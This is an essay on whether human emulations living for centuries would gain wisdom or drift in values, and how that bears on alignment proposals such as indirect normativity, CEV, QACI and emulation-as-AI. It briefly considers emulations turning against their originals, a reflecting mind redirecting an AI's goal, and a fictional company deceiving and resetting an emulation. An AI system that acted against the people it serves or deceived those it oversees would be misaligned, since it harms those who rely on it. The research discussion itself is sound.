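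The gap was widest over eating meat. Sixty per cent of ethicists thought it morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of other philosophers and 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy.

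In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a repeat of the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. The results were similar, except that the ethicists in this survey did report eating less meat. Neither survey followed people over time, so ethicists might have behaved worse without their training, though the data contain no evidence of this.

Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer found more encouraging evidence in an experiment. They assigned more than a thousand students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or a different topic, then examined their purchases on campus. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and didn't change in the other. Thinking about a particular habit can evidently alter it a little. But an emulation that studied moral philosophy for two hundred years might well become stricter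 in its opinions without behaving much differently.

### What turns experience into wisdom

Clinical psychologists spend their careers dealing with other people's crises. In two of the Berlin studies, they scored higher on wisdom than people with similar education in other professions, and intelligence and personality didn't fully explain the difference. Even with this relevant experience, they averaged only 3.8 out of 7, and most fell well short of what Baltes and Staudinger call wise.

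Some improvements take much less time. When people discussed a Berlin problem with someone they knew well and then had time to think before answering, their scores rose by almost a standard deviation. Imagining a conversation with someone they respected also helped. In two experiments by Grossmann, people reasoned better when they considered a problem from a distance, as an outsider might. None of these people had gained new experience of life, but they made better use of what they had, which a person can fail to do for decades. *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* likewise concludes that how people reflect on events matters more than which events they go through.

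Living longer doesn't guarantee the feedback people need to improve their judgment. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and they can find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but a woman who advises a friend to leave her husband never learns how the marriage would have gone, even if she gives such advice for another century. Emulations could get better feedback, because two copies of the same person could make opposite choices and compare the results. But a fast emulation would learn much less from advising people in the slower outside world, because it might wait subjective centuries to find out how the advice turned out.

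Living longer doesn't automatically bring contact with people who disagree either. If Grossmann and colleagues are right about the Americans, people learn to see several sides of an issue partly through conflict. An emulation that lived mainly among copies of itself might seldom hear an opinion it didn't already hold.

### From 70 to 300

Anyone who expects a 300-year-old to be wiser than a 70-year-old has to assume that people become wiser between 30 and 70 and would keep doing so. The American correlation of 0.53 is the best evidence for the first assumption, but two other explanations could account for at least part of it.

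Wise people may live longer, and Grossmann found that wise reasoning was associated with longevity. But selective survival can't explain the whole difference between age groups. In the American sample, a correlation of 0.53 with age corresponds to a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations between people aged 32 and 68. If the least wise fifth of people died between those ages, the average among the survivors would rise by only 0.35 standard deviations. If less wise people do die sooner, the level scores in the Berlin studies could hide a slight decline in the survivors' wisdom.

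Selection could be much stronger among emulations. If an operator deleted the half with the worst judgement every fifty years, the remaining population would soon be very wise, even if no emulation had learned anything.

Differences between generations are harder to rule out, as with values. The older Americans may have reasoned that way since their twenties, and nobody has retested them years later on the same conflicts.

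Even if the American gain is real, it can't continue at that rate for long. A linear extrapolation gives nearly 11 standard deviations over 300 years. The coders rate each aspect of an answer from 1 to 3, so someone who already earned the top rating every time couldn't score any higher, however much wiser she became.

People might also run out of new things to learn. Suppose life presents 50 kinds of serious problem, and a person meets one problem a year, chosen at random, and learns only from kinds that are new to her. She would have met about 28 kinds after 40 years, about 48 after 150 years, and nearly all 50 after 300 years. She would be a good deal wiser by then than after an ordinary adult life, but almost all of that gain would have come in the first 150 years. Some problems are actually much rarer than others, and a changing society creates new ones, so she would keep learning for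 longer. She would also forget some of what she had learned, and if she kept doing the same work among the same people, she might never meet most of the 50.

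## When a change of values is growth and when it is drift

A woman who grew wiser over 300 years would probably change some of her values, but so would a woman who spent those years in a cult, and a questionnaire might record the same change in both. Value drift is a change of values that the person would not endorse, or that came about by a process that does not track reasons. This definition doesn't specify whether the person has to endorse the change before or after it happens, or how to tell whether a process tracks reasons.

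### Learning, maturing and changes of taste

Learning can change what someone does without changing what she wants. If a donor learns that a hospice is badly run and gives to another instead, she still wants dying people to have good care. But suppose a judge who believes in long sentences comes to oppose them after visiting prisons for twenty years. She may have learned what prison does to people, or she may have grown fond of the prisoners and stopped thinking about their victims. She may not know how much each contributed.

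As people mature, they gain experience and self-control, and what they want changes. A teenager may stop caring so much about being admired, for example. If a man wanted to be a great physicist at 25 but at 50 mostly wants to spend his evenings with his family, it is harder to tell whether he has matured or given up. People tend to call such a change maturing because it is common, but this standard can't be applied beyond an ordinary lifespan. Nobody knows how people usually change between the ages of 150 and 200, so nobody could assure an emulation of that age that its changes were normal.

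A change of taste, such as going from jazz to folk music, gives little reason for regret. The composer who had herself copied to write operas, and ended up gardening, may have lost more than a taste. One test is whether, before the copying, she would have taken a pill that made her enjoy gardening as much as composing. If she would have taken it happily, she mainly wanted enjoyment, and she still has it. If she would have refused because she thought the operas were worth writing, she has lost an aim she wanted to keep.

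### Three tests

Whether the earlier self would approve of a change is an unreliable test of growth. John Newton captained slave ships in the 1750s and wrote that he had felt no scruples about the trade. By 1788 he was a clergyman campaigning against it. The young Newton might well have despised the clergyman he became, but the change was surely growth. Earlier selves can also approve of changes for the worse. A young man desperate to be rich might welcome a drug that stopped him caring about his poorer relations.

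The later self's approval is even less reliable, because the later self judges by its new values. In a 2021 essay on idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that if someone brainwashed him into wanting only paperclips, he could easily come to regard the brainwashing as the moment he saw the truth. Disapproval is more informative. Suppose good and bad changes are equally common, and people later approve of 95 per cent of the good ones and 90 per cent of the bad. Approval then raises the chance that a change was good from 50 per cent to only 51, while disapproval lowers it to 33.

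The remaining test is whether the change came from a process that tracks reasons, which means roughly that the person would have ended up with different values if the reasons had been different. If an orator could have talked his audience into anything, their new convictions fail the test. So does a change caused by a fault in how an emulation's model adjusts its connections. But parents come to love whichever child they have, and people grow attached to whichever town they grew up in. These attachments also have little to do with reasons, yet few people would call them drift.

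Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Unlike the orator, the novel can't persuade people of just anything, because its effect depends on what it is about. An altruist who knew about this effect would have to decide whether reading the novel would teach her or corrupt her. She can predict that she would afterwards conclude it had taught her, so that conclusion doesn't help her decide.

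A change can also be welcome even if it fails the test. If a stroke makes a cruel man gentle, his values have drifted by the definition above, but his family may be delighted.

Approval at every step doesn't guarantee a good result either. Suppose an emulation has a staff of other emulations who work eight hours a day, and every year it adds two minutes to their workday. Each increase seems reasonable to it before and after. After 300 years, its staff work 18 hours a day, which would have horrified it at the start.

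Comparing each year with the first year, instead of with the year before, would reveal the problem. But if Newton had come to oppose slavery in equally small steps, the same comparison would have counted against him. A large total change is therefore a good reason to re-examine the steps, but it doesn't show that any of them was wrong.

### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case in which a man tries to protect his values from his older self. In the version given in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), a young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that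 his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

Suppose he changes his mind in middle age and asks her to revoke the document. Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel unable to accept a release from this man, because she made her promise to the young man she married. She might feel as if she had obligations to two different people.

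The young man has some reason to distrust his older self. Owning land gives people a motive to believe that landowners deserve it, so he can predict that he will change his mind whether or not there are good reasons to. But the promise also applies if he changes his mind because he has learned something. If he discovered that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within five years, and that a trust would protect them better, his wife would still have to refuse his request.

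She could instead have promised to refuse unless he gave a reason that would have persuaded him at 25. The moneylenders might be such a reason, but a new fondness for country houses would not. This is a better promise, though a clever man who wants to keep his land can usually find a respectable argument for keeping it. It would still prevent him from acting on a change as deep as Newton's.

Such a promise becomes harder to justify as a life gets longer. At 50, the nobleman has lived twice as long as the young man who bound him at 25. An emulation that bound itself at 25 would, at 325, have lived thirteen times as long as the person who made the decision.

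### Working towards values one does not yet have

The nobleman treats any departure from his present ideals as a loss, but people sometimes set out to acquire new values. In a 2018 book on aspiration, the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music-appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She can't yet hear what is good about it, so she can't fully explain why she is taking the class. If she wanted only a good grade, she would be pursuing something she already values. Instead, she suspects that her present reasons are inadequate and hopes to understand better ones later.

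This gives the earlier self a role that the approval test leaves out. The student can't judge her future values by her present ones, but she wants to become someone who understands music better. Her later life can therefore relate to her present aims in the way Bernard Williams required, even though she can't yet say what she will value in a late Beethoven quartet.

Aspiration differs from drift in that the person works at it and can fail. If the student still finds the quartets tedious after five years, she knows she has not got what she hoped for. The emulation that lengthened its staff's hours had no such aim, so it had no standard by which to notice a failure. Aspiration makes a change more clearly the person's own, but it does not guarantee that the change is an improvement. A young man can work just as hard at becoming ruthless, helped by older men he admires, and at the end he may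 believe that he finally understands how the world works.

### How many people Methuselah would be

The nobleman asks his wife to treat his older self as someone else. The philosopher David Lewis's 1976 paper *Survival and Identity* develops a similar idea using Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. Lewis imagines that Methuselah's new memories gradually crowd out the old ones and that his opinions and ambitions also fade. At 900, Methuselah shares no interests, memories or character traits with the man he was at 24. Lewis thinks philosophers should count him as literally a different person after about a century and a half.

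To make the case exact, Lewis supposes that any two moments of Methuselah's life have enough mental connection if they are no more than 137 years apart, and too little otherwise. *Survival and Identity*, a set of lecture notes on Lewis's paper, explains that he thinks of a person as made up of stages, each of them the person during a short time. A person is a collection of stages that are all connected with one another, and no larger collection of this kind contains it. By this definition, every stretch of exactly 137 years in Methuselah's life is a person.

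Lewis's definition counts every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life as a person, including stretches that overlap. Dividing his life into seven consecutive people, with ten years left over, would make the man of 136 and the man of 138 different people, although they share almost everything. The table compares Methuselah with a person who lives 30 years before being copied and 300 subjective years afterwards, assuming that connections fade at the same rate.

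| | Methuselah, 969 years | Person and emulation, 330 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches laid end to end | 7, with 10 years left over | 2, with 56 years left over |
| Stretches that begin on a birthday, counting the day of birth | 833 | 194 |
| Stretches that begin at any instant | Infinitely many | Infinitely many |

The last row gives Lewis's answer, but he doesn't think anyone would notice that many people were present. All the people present at any one moment share the same stage, so for everyday purposes we can count them as one, just as two roads that share a bridge count as one road to somebody crossing it. At a speed-up of 100, each person would last about 16 months of calendar time.

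The overlap doesn't depend on the arbitrary number 137. *Identity and Personal Identity* derives it from two assumptions. For any two successive years, some single person is present in both, but no single person is present in both the first year and the last. The person present in the first year must therefore have a last year, say year 400. Someone must be present in both year 400 and year 401, and it can't be him, so two people occupy the same body and think the same thoughts in year 400.

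### Connectedness and continuity

Many philosophers would rather deny that Methuselah becomes someone else. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit distinguishes two relations between the parts of a life. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. A man of 300 may remember nothing of being 30, but he remembers being 250, when he remembered being 200, and so on back to 30.

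Suppose that half of someone's direct links disappear every fifty years. She keeps nearly 99 per cent of them from one year to the next, so continuity, which either holds or doesn't, holds throughout. But connectedness has degrees, and after 300 years it has almost gone, because fewer than 2 per cent of the original links remain.

Parfit thinks Methuselah would become a different person only in the sense that we might call a greatly changed friend a different person. He would literally become someone else only if there were a break in continuity. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) likewise describes the standard psychological theory of identity as not requiring connectedness, and criticises Lewis for requiring it.

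Parfit also objects to Lewis's attempt to show that identity and mental connection are both what matter in survival. His main example is a person who divides in two, but the objection also applies to Methuselah. On Lewis's count, one person exists from age 300 to age 437. At 430 he has close mental connections with the man of 440 and may be saving money for him, but he stops existing at 437. If mental connection is what matters, he has what matters in survival even though he does not survive to 440.

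Lewis responded in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983) that people who share a stage also share their thoughts, so none of them can wish for his own survival in particular, only that at least one of them survives. At 430, that wish comes true because some of those present will reach 440, but it is less than most people mean when they hope to survive.

Parfit concludes that psychological connections matter more than identity, and that people need not be irrational to care less about their distant future if fewer of their present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. He adds that this may still be morally questionable, since later selves have no say in what earlier ones decide. For example, a woman of thirty who agreed to two centuries of dull work in exchange for a comfortable first decade would treat her later self much as a careless government treats future taxpayers.

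Whether a long life contains one person or several therefore doesn't settle whether values have drifted. One person can lose all his ideals in a year, and a founder and her successor can share theirs for decades. If the nobleman mainly cares that the peasants get the land, he should worry about whether his ideals will last, even if he is certain that he will remain the same person.

### Why ideal reflection may not give one answer

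One could try to repair the approval tests by asking what a person would value if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through perfectly. This test allows for growth, because Newton might have condemned slavery much sooner if he had reflected properly, and it rules out brainwashing. Some proposals for AI rely on the same idea. Carlsmith is sympathetic to it but doubts that it yields a single set of values.

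The order in which someone learns things could affect the values she ends up with. Imagine a scale on which 0 means caring only about one's own family and 100 means caring equally about everyone. A woman starts at 50. One book argues for 0 and another for 100, and each moves her halfway from her current position to its own. If she reads the family book first, she goes to 25 and then to 62.5. If she reads the family book second, she goes to 75 and then to 37.5. Rereading them in turn forever wouldn't settle her values, because she would end up alternating between about 33 and 67.

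She could avoid the problem by giving her starting view and both books equal weight, which would leave her at 50 whichever book she read first. But someone has to decide that equal weights are right, and more facts about the world may not settle that. She could rely on her present opinions about how to reflect, but those may be confused or mistaken. To rely on the opinions she would have after ideal reflection, she must already know which kind of reflection is ideal. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to settle the disagreement by a vote using the best method.

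Perfect knowledge might turn a person into something she had no reason to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons no human could understand. The being tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has gone wrong, and he suspects there may be no fact about which it is.

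One reply is that some dependence on the path is harmless. Someone who might have become either a cellist or a doctor hasn't made a mistake by becoming one of them, and the cellist can usually see why a person would want to be a doctor. Different paths may also lead to many of the same values. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible idealised version of himself would want to torture cats, so torturing them would be a mistake for him even if those versions disagreed about much else.

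A researcher could run a hundred emulated copies of one person through different lives and see where their values converged. Agreement would be some evidence that the change was growth, though not conclusive, because all the copies would start with the same prejudices and might share the same fault in the model. If half of them became devoted to helping strangers and the other half came to despise it, each half would probably be horrified by the other, and the original person's values would not be enough to determine which half had drifted.

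Carlsmith thinks that people sometimes have to choose at this point, since knowing what they would become under certain conditions doesn't oblige them to accept it. Before being copied, the composer could decide that any path ending in cruelty would be a failure, however strongly her later self approved of it. She might also decide that she didn't mind ending up with either operas or a garden.

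## Proposals to run emulated humans for long subjective periods

Some AI researchers have proposed giving an emulated person or group centuries of subjective time to work out what a very powerful AI should do. They propose this because human judgement is slow and scarce. A company about to switch on such an AI might have weeks to settle questions that philosophers have argued about for more than two thousand years. Emulations running 1,000 times faster than a human brain could do a century of thinking in about five weeks.

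Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. Designers specify a process for finding the right values, rather than listing them, and build the AI to act on whatever the process finds. The outcome then depends heavily on the state of mind of whoever does the thinking. If she loses interest after fifty years, or comes to want something that would have appalled her at the start, the AI will still act on whatever she concludes.

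### One person with an unlimited computer

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the idea into mathematics. In outline, his design has five steps:

1. Researchers collect a large amount of data about one volunteer's brain.
2. They define a mathematical model of the person, roughly as whatever model best explains the data.
3. They define an imaginary computer with no limits on speed or memory, and suppose that the modelled person can use it.
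4. The person thinks for as long as she likes, and the process finally outputs a number.
5. The AI's only goal is to make that number as large as possible.

A single number could guide an AI because the person can make the number depend on what the AI does. For example, she could write a program that simulates the Earth, with the AI in it, and scores the result. The AI would then get a high number only by acting in ways that her program scores highly.

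Nobody has to carry out this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the design, compares the process to defining a number as the count of primes below some enormous limit, a definition that is exact even if no one can finish the count. The AI would have to estimate the answer, and some estimates should be easy. For instance, it could be fairly sure that the person would give a low score to a world in which the AI tortured people.

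In *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the design, critics doubted that an early AI could get even that far from raw brain data. Christiano replied that it could ask people, or use their understanding of one another. One critic answered that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could use any of this, and that nobody knows how to define torture for it. Another pointed out that an AI that could find the answer only by running the whole process might use up the universe's resources.

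If the AI only estimates what a person would decide after centuries of thinking, nobody has to live through those centuries. Boredom can still spoil the result, because the AI's goal depends on that decision. If the person would have gone mad in the fortieth year, an accurate AI would predict this and pursue whatever she would have chosen afterwards.

One participant in the discussion imagined a man being kidnapped and put in a box to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure someone called Brad of cancer. The prisoner might become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment might distract him or change his values. If he knew that the simulation would stop as soon as he answered, he might think only about his death. Carstensen's research gives this last worry some support, since people who sense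 that an ending is near tend to put the people they love ahead of learning anything new.

Christiano answered that the person would not be in an empty box. With unlimited computing power, she would early on make herself extremely pleasant surroundings. She could also create a community to work with, made up of emulations of herself, of other people, or of people found in simulated worlds like Earth. This is a good reply to the kidnapping story, because she would have the variety, company and control over her work that the prisoner lacks.

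It is a weaker reply to the worry about her values. Participants pointed out that her first choices about her surroundings could affect every later one. She might begin by creating an attractive companion and end by stimulating her own pleasure directly, and with no deadline she could put off the moral question forever. If she did create a community, she would have to organise it and keep everyone's values, including her own, from drifting before the real work began. Christiano himself added that someone who realised she existed only in a hypothetical situation might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter. She could then direct the AI to serve them instead of us.

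*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also points out that small decisions about the model could affect the outcome after hundreds of subjective years. For example, designers might leave out hunger because hungry people are less generous, but people who could never go hungry might lose some of their sympathy for those who do. Choosing when to stop is just as difficult, although the exact length would matter less if the person's moral views settled down in the long run, which the post considers possible.

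Christiano claimed only that his design was, as far as he knew, the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restriction. He didn't think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

### Predicting what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had earlier proposed a goal for an AI that refers to humanity as a whole. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people would predictably share them. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they didn't want to be turned into paperclips.

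Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't require anyone to live for centuries, even hypothetically. It stipulates that people are better informed, whereas the person in Christiano's proposal must study for a long time to become so and might be worn out by the end. An AI that could directly predict what better-informed people would want wouldn't need to run an emulation that might become bored or go mad.

Value drift is harder to rule out by assumption. The wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* includes the condition that people "had grown up farther together". The AI would have to choose which imaginary history to predict. Carlsmith's doubts about ideal reflection suggest that the result might depend on that choice.

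### A chain of single days

Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, proposed question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), a design in which nobody has to think for longer than a day at a time. Leake and Persson later wrote it out mathematically in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*.

In Leake's example, the user is a woman called Cindy, who knows how the scheme is supposed to work. The AI first sends her a file containing a gigabyte of random data, and by the end of the day she sends a file back. No other day in history is likely to involve the same random data, so the AI can use it to identify this day and this person.

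The AI must then work out what Cindy would have sent back if the file had contained a different message, such as a question about what the AI's goal should be. The imagined Cindy works on this for a day and writes down her progress. She can then ask the AI to imagine the same day again, with her notes in place of the random data. The next Cindy doesn't remember the previous one's work, but she can read the notes. This continues until a Cindy begins her answer with an agreed phrase meaning she has finished, followed by a mathematical statement of the goal.

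The real day is already over when the AI starts to pursue its goal, so the AI can't influence Cindy to give an answer that would be easy to satisfy. She also can't become jaded, since every Cindy starts with the mood and interests of the original morning. But critics pointed out that the chain could still go wrong if a truck hit Cindy on a walk, or if she spilled coffee on her keyboard and sent nonsense that the AI treated as a command.

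Such accidents matter because the chain is so long. If one day in 100,000 goes badly enough to ruin everything after it, a chain of 300 years, or about 110,000 days, has only about a one in three chance of avoiding such a day. Leake proposes putting slightly different versions of each question to, say, a thousand Cindys and discarding missing or garbled answers. Even three Cindys a day, with a majority vote, would reduce the risk over the whole period to about one in 30,000 if their mistakes were independent.

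Unlike spilt coffee, a seductive bad argument isn't independent in this sense. If it persuades one Cindy, it will probably persuade most of the others, because they are the same person on the same day. Leake admits that strange ideas might take over the whole chain, and her only answer is that this seems unlikely enough to her.

Another critic doubted that Cindy could solve the problem at all if she kept losing her memory. At 250 words a minute, she could read about 720,000 characters in eight hours, less than a thousandth of the roughly one billion characters of plain text that a gigabyte file holds. Leake suggests that the Cindys could build up software to help them use the notes. The software would help them look things up, but it would help less with a skill that takes years to learn.

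### Letting the emulation act

In the designs so far, people only decide on a goal, and a separate AI pursues it. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online post from 2025, proposes that the emulation itself should be the powerful AI. It starts from the observation that a faster copy of a person, made by scanning their brain, would probably want much the same things as the original.

Nobody can make such a scan yet, so the proposal is to train a program to imitate the person. The program would predict what the person does next, using recordings from their brain and body. At first these would be so recent that they nearly revealed the next action. The trainers would then supply older and older recordings, so that the program had to learn how the person thinks. Once it worked, its operators could run it faster, perhaps to do safety research at 100 times human speed. The eventual aim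 is to emulate many people, possibly everyone, each with their own values.

The author distinguishes two claims about how well a copy would serve its original. Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the original person. It would want her to survive, and would protect her if it became all-powerful. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that an emulation could share its original's aims almost perfectly, and could even put her wellbeing ahead of its own. The author is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is approximately true of some people but not others.

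The post mentions madness only briefly. Its author accepts that someone could ruin an emulation by running it 10,000 times faster than everything else "until it goes insane", but thinks, without explaining how, that any reasonably competent plan would avoid this. Speed alone shouldn't harm an emulation, because everything inside the model would speed up equally. But if someone outside took a minute to reply, the emulation would experience a wait of about a week, so a competent plan would at least need to give it company running at the same speed.

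The author takes drift more seriously. Without deliberate countermeasures, an emulation copied once would gradually diverge from the original person, and would have to keep studying her to remember exactly what she wanted. The author suspects that in most cases strong sufficiency would eventually become weak sufficiency, or perhaps something worse.

One commenter thought that a much faster copy would diverge quickly, partly because conversation would become easier and more boring for it. The author replied that people usually endorse changes in their own values, and that it is hard to imagine hating one's past self enough to want him dead. The commenter gave such endorsement little weight, and could imagine being horrified by a future self after hundreds of years of drift. The author's point about the past self supports only the weak claim that the copy would not want that self dead. The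 copy could still abandon its past self's goals, as a man may feel protective towards the boy he was at fifteen but not intend to carry out the boy's plans.

Studying the original would not completely solve the problem either. At a speed-up of 100, she would age only three years while the emulation lived 300, so keeping track of her would be fairly easy. However, an emulation that knew exactly what she wanted might no longer want it. A surer method would be to replace the emulation with a new copy of her every calendar month, so that no copy lived longer than about eight subjective years. But each new copy would have to relearn from notes what the last one had discovered.

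The post also describes a much shorter use, in which an emulation could run for only twenty seconds of real time and warn its original that she would soon regret a step in her reasoning. At a speed-up of 100, it would have about half an hour to think, which is hardly long enough for its values to drift.

### Values in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, worries that human values may not be safe outside the conditions people are used to. Machine-learning programs often work well on data like their training data and fail on data that is very different. A person's decency may likewise depend on living among equals who can object. In the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he wrote that he was scared of what people might do with the resources of stars or galaxies, and mentioned the saying that power corrupts.

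Corruption by power is a different danger from value drift. An emulation could do something terrible on its first day in power, before its values had changed, because they had never been tested in that position. The panel studies of value stability are little help here, because they followed people living with ordinary jobs, neighbours and laws. Someone who kept the same values through forty years of office work might still become a tyrant if she could copy herself a million times.

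A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on their environment, especially on what earns status among the people around them. Some groups may reward members for refusing to reconsider their views. An emulation of someone from such a group might drift very little over 300 years, but only because it had done very little of the reflection its makers wanted.

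The 2025 post's author replied to Wei Dai that designers could choose the first emulations for their ability in philosophy. If some emulations turned out badly, the others could band together to enforce rules, as people do now. Wei Dai answered that people who are good at philosophy are not typical. They are more likely to be atheists, for example, so many others would object to being governed by their conclusions. He also doubted that an ordinary person's emulation would necessarily be able or willing to make the philosophical progress the plan needs.

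Wei Dai would accept running carefully chosen emulations, but only after a pause in AI development of at least several decades, and probably after researchers had found ways to make people more intelligent. The author liked the idea of a long pause but doubted that governments could enforce one as computing power became cheaper. Their disagreement is therefore partly about how much time is available, since someone who expects disaster in five years may find a plan sensible that would look reckless with fifty years to spare.

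### What designers would owe an emulation

If emulations have experiences, running one for centuries is also something done to a person. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, tell the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests her in virtual worlds, erases her memories, rewrites her unwanted thoughts and then sells her labour. Bradley and Saad argue that it plausibly wrongs her in ten ways:

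- by creating her for its own purposes
- by destroying many versions of her
- by making her suffer
- by deceiving her about where she is
- by brainwashing her
- by watching her constantly
- by exploiting her work
- by confining her
- by stunting her abilities
- by giving her no say in the rules she lives under

In the story, Emma works much less well after about a hundred subjective years, although her hardware doesn't age. The company therefore keeps returning her to earlier states, and for office work it prefers one in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. Bradley and Saad invented this decline, so it is not evidence that emulations would wear out, but it shows what a company might do if they did.

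The company might answer that Emma's life is good on the whole, especially if it gives her a lot of pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since many people buy cheaper meat when they could buy meat from animals that lived well. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who notes that he can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. Pleasure for later versions of Emma also would not benefit the earlier ones that the company destroyed.

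Bradley and Saad don't claim that ethical treatment is impossible, and some of the proposals avoid part of the problem. Cindy agrees to the plan in advance and knows what is happening, so nobody deceives her. Christiano's AI might never emulate anyone, but it might have to predict a person in so much detail that the prediction amounted to emulating her, and then she could suffer without anyone intending it.

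Leake's chain raises the question of destruction most sharply, because if the AI ran it in full, there would be more than 100,000 Cindys over 300 years, each stopped after a day. Bradley and Saad allow that a person might survive having her memory erased, but they regard deleting a copy entirely as destroying someone. Leake suggests that the AI could store the Cindys, or recreate them later, and let them live in the good world they had helped bring about. She adds that if she were the user, she would probably accept even their permanent deletion as a small loss for a better chance of saving the world. A copy who wakes up with one day left may not feel the same, even though she remembers agreeing.

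Bad treatment could also defeat the plan's purpose. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that an emulation made to work constantly for no reward might turn against its original. Another commenter feared that people would run emulations on private servers and do whatever they liked to them in secret. The author expected early emulations to help write laws to prevent this, and thought people would put a great deal of work into planning once the technology was close.

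### One long life, many short ones or a changing community

The operators of such a project would have to decide how long to run each emulation before replacing it with a fresh one. One long life preserves the most skill, because a person who has spent a century on a problem knows which approaches failed and why, including much that she never wrote down. She would still need notes, since she would forget a great deal.

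An emulated person's boredom would depend more on her circumstances than on how many years she lived. If pleasures regain their appeal and she can change her work, rest and see friends, the evidence gives no reason to expect steadily growing misery. Her interest in the assigned question is less secure, and may fade once she stops learning from it. Value drift is the greatest risk, because extrapolations from ordinary lives range from keeping almost none of one's original position to keeping most of it. If Hanson is right that experienced minds become inflexible, she might also defend an early mistake for 200 years.

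Restarting an emulation removes the drift it has accumulated while running, but each new copy has to catch up on the project. The table is based on the assumptions that catching up takes a month and that the project lasts 300 subjective years.

| Length of each life | Number of lives | Time spent catching up | Time left for new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about 110,000 | all of it | none |
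| 1 year | 300 | 25 years | 275 years |
| 30 years | 10 | 9 months | just over 299 years |
| 300 years | 1 | none | 300 years |

With these invented numbers, thirty-year lives lose almost no time to catching up. But the notes would grow, and if reading them took a year, a project that used one-year lives would stop making progress. Leake's single days could work only if most of the problem divides into parts that someone can understand and finish in a day.

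A fresh copy also protects the original values, because she can reject conclusions that horrify her, but this can block moral growth. The judge changed her mind about long sentences after twenty years of visiting prisons. If she had restarted every morning with only a written summary, she might have rejected the conclusion every time. The notes can also become more extreme over time, if each copy trusts the summary she receives and takes it a little further.

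A copy who knows she will be gone by evening may prefer to spend the day thinking about her family rather than ethics. Deceiving her about this, as the company deceives Emma, might keep her working, but it would be wrong for the reasons Bradley and Saad give. The prospect might trouble her less if she believed she would live on through the next copy, or that someone would wake her again later.

In a changing community, people could leave when they lost interest, and newcomers could learn from colleagues as well as from notes. Members who disagreed might notice mistakes that a hundred copies of one person would all make, and Grossmann's work suggests that dealing with disagreement may make people wiser. The risk is that the group would drift instead of its individual members.

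Suppose a community has 100 members whose values all move in the same direction by 0.01 standard deviations a year. If everyone stayed for 300 years, the average would move by 3 standard deviations. If two members left each year and copies saved at the start of the project replaced them, members would eventually have served about 50 years on average, and the shift would level off at about half a standard deviation. But replacement limits the shift only if newcomers keep their own values. If they adopted the group's values on arrival, the average could still move by 3 standard deviations.

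Competition could also make a community's values very different without any individual changing, if altered minds replaced the original ones. A commenter on the 2025 post imagined one company that uses only faithful emulations and another that builds minds with a working memory of a million items, and asked which would win. The author hoped that regulation, or better ways for emulations to improve themselves, would favour the first.

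Researchers could test part of this comparison with living people. They could have a relay of volunteers work on a difficult problem for one day each, starting only from the previous person's notes, and compare the result with that of one person who worked on it for the same total number of days. If the relay did much worse, longer lives might be worth the added risk of drift.
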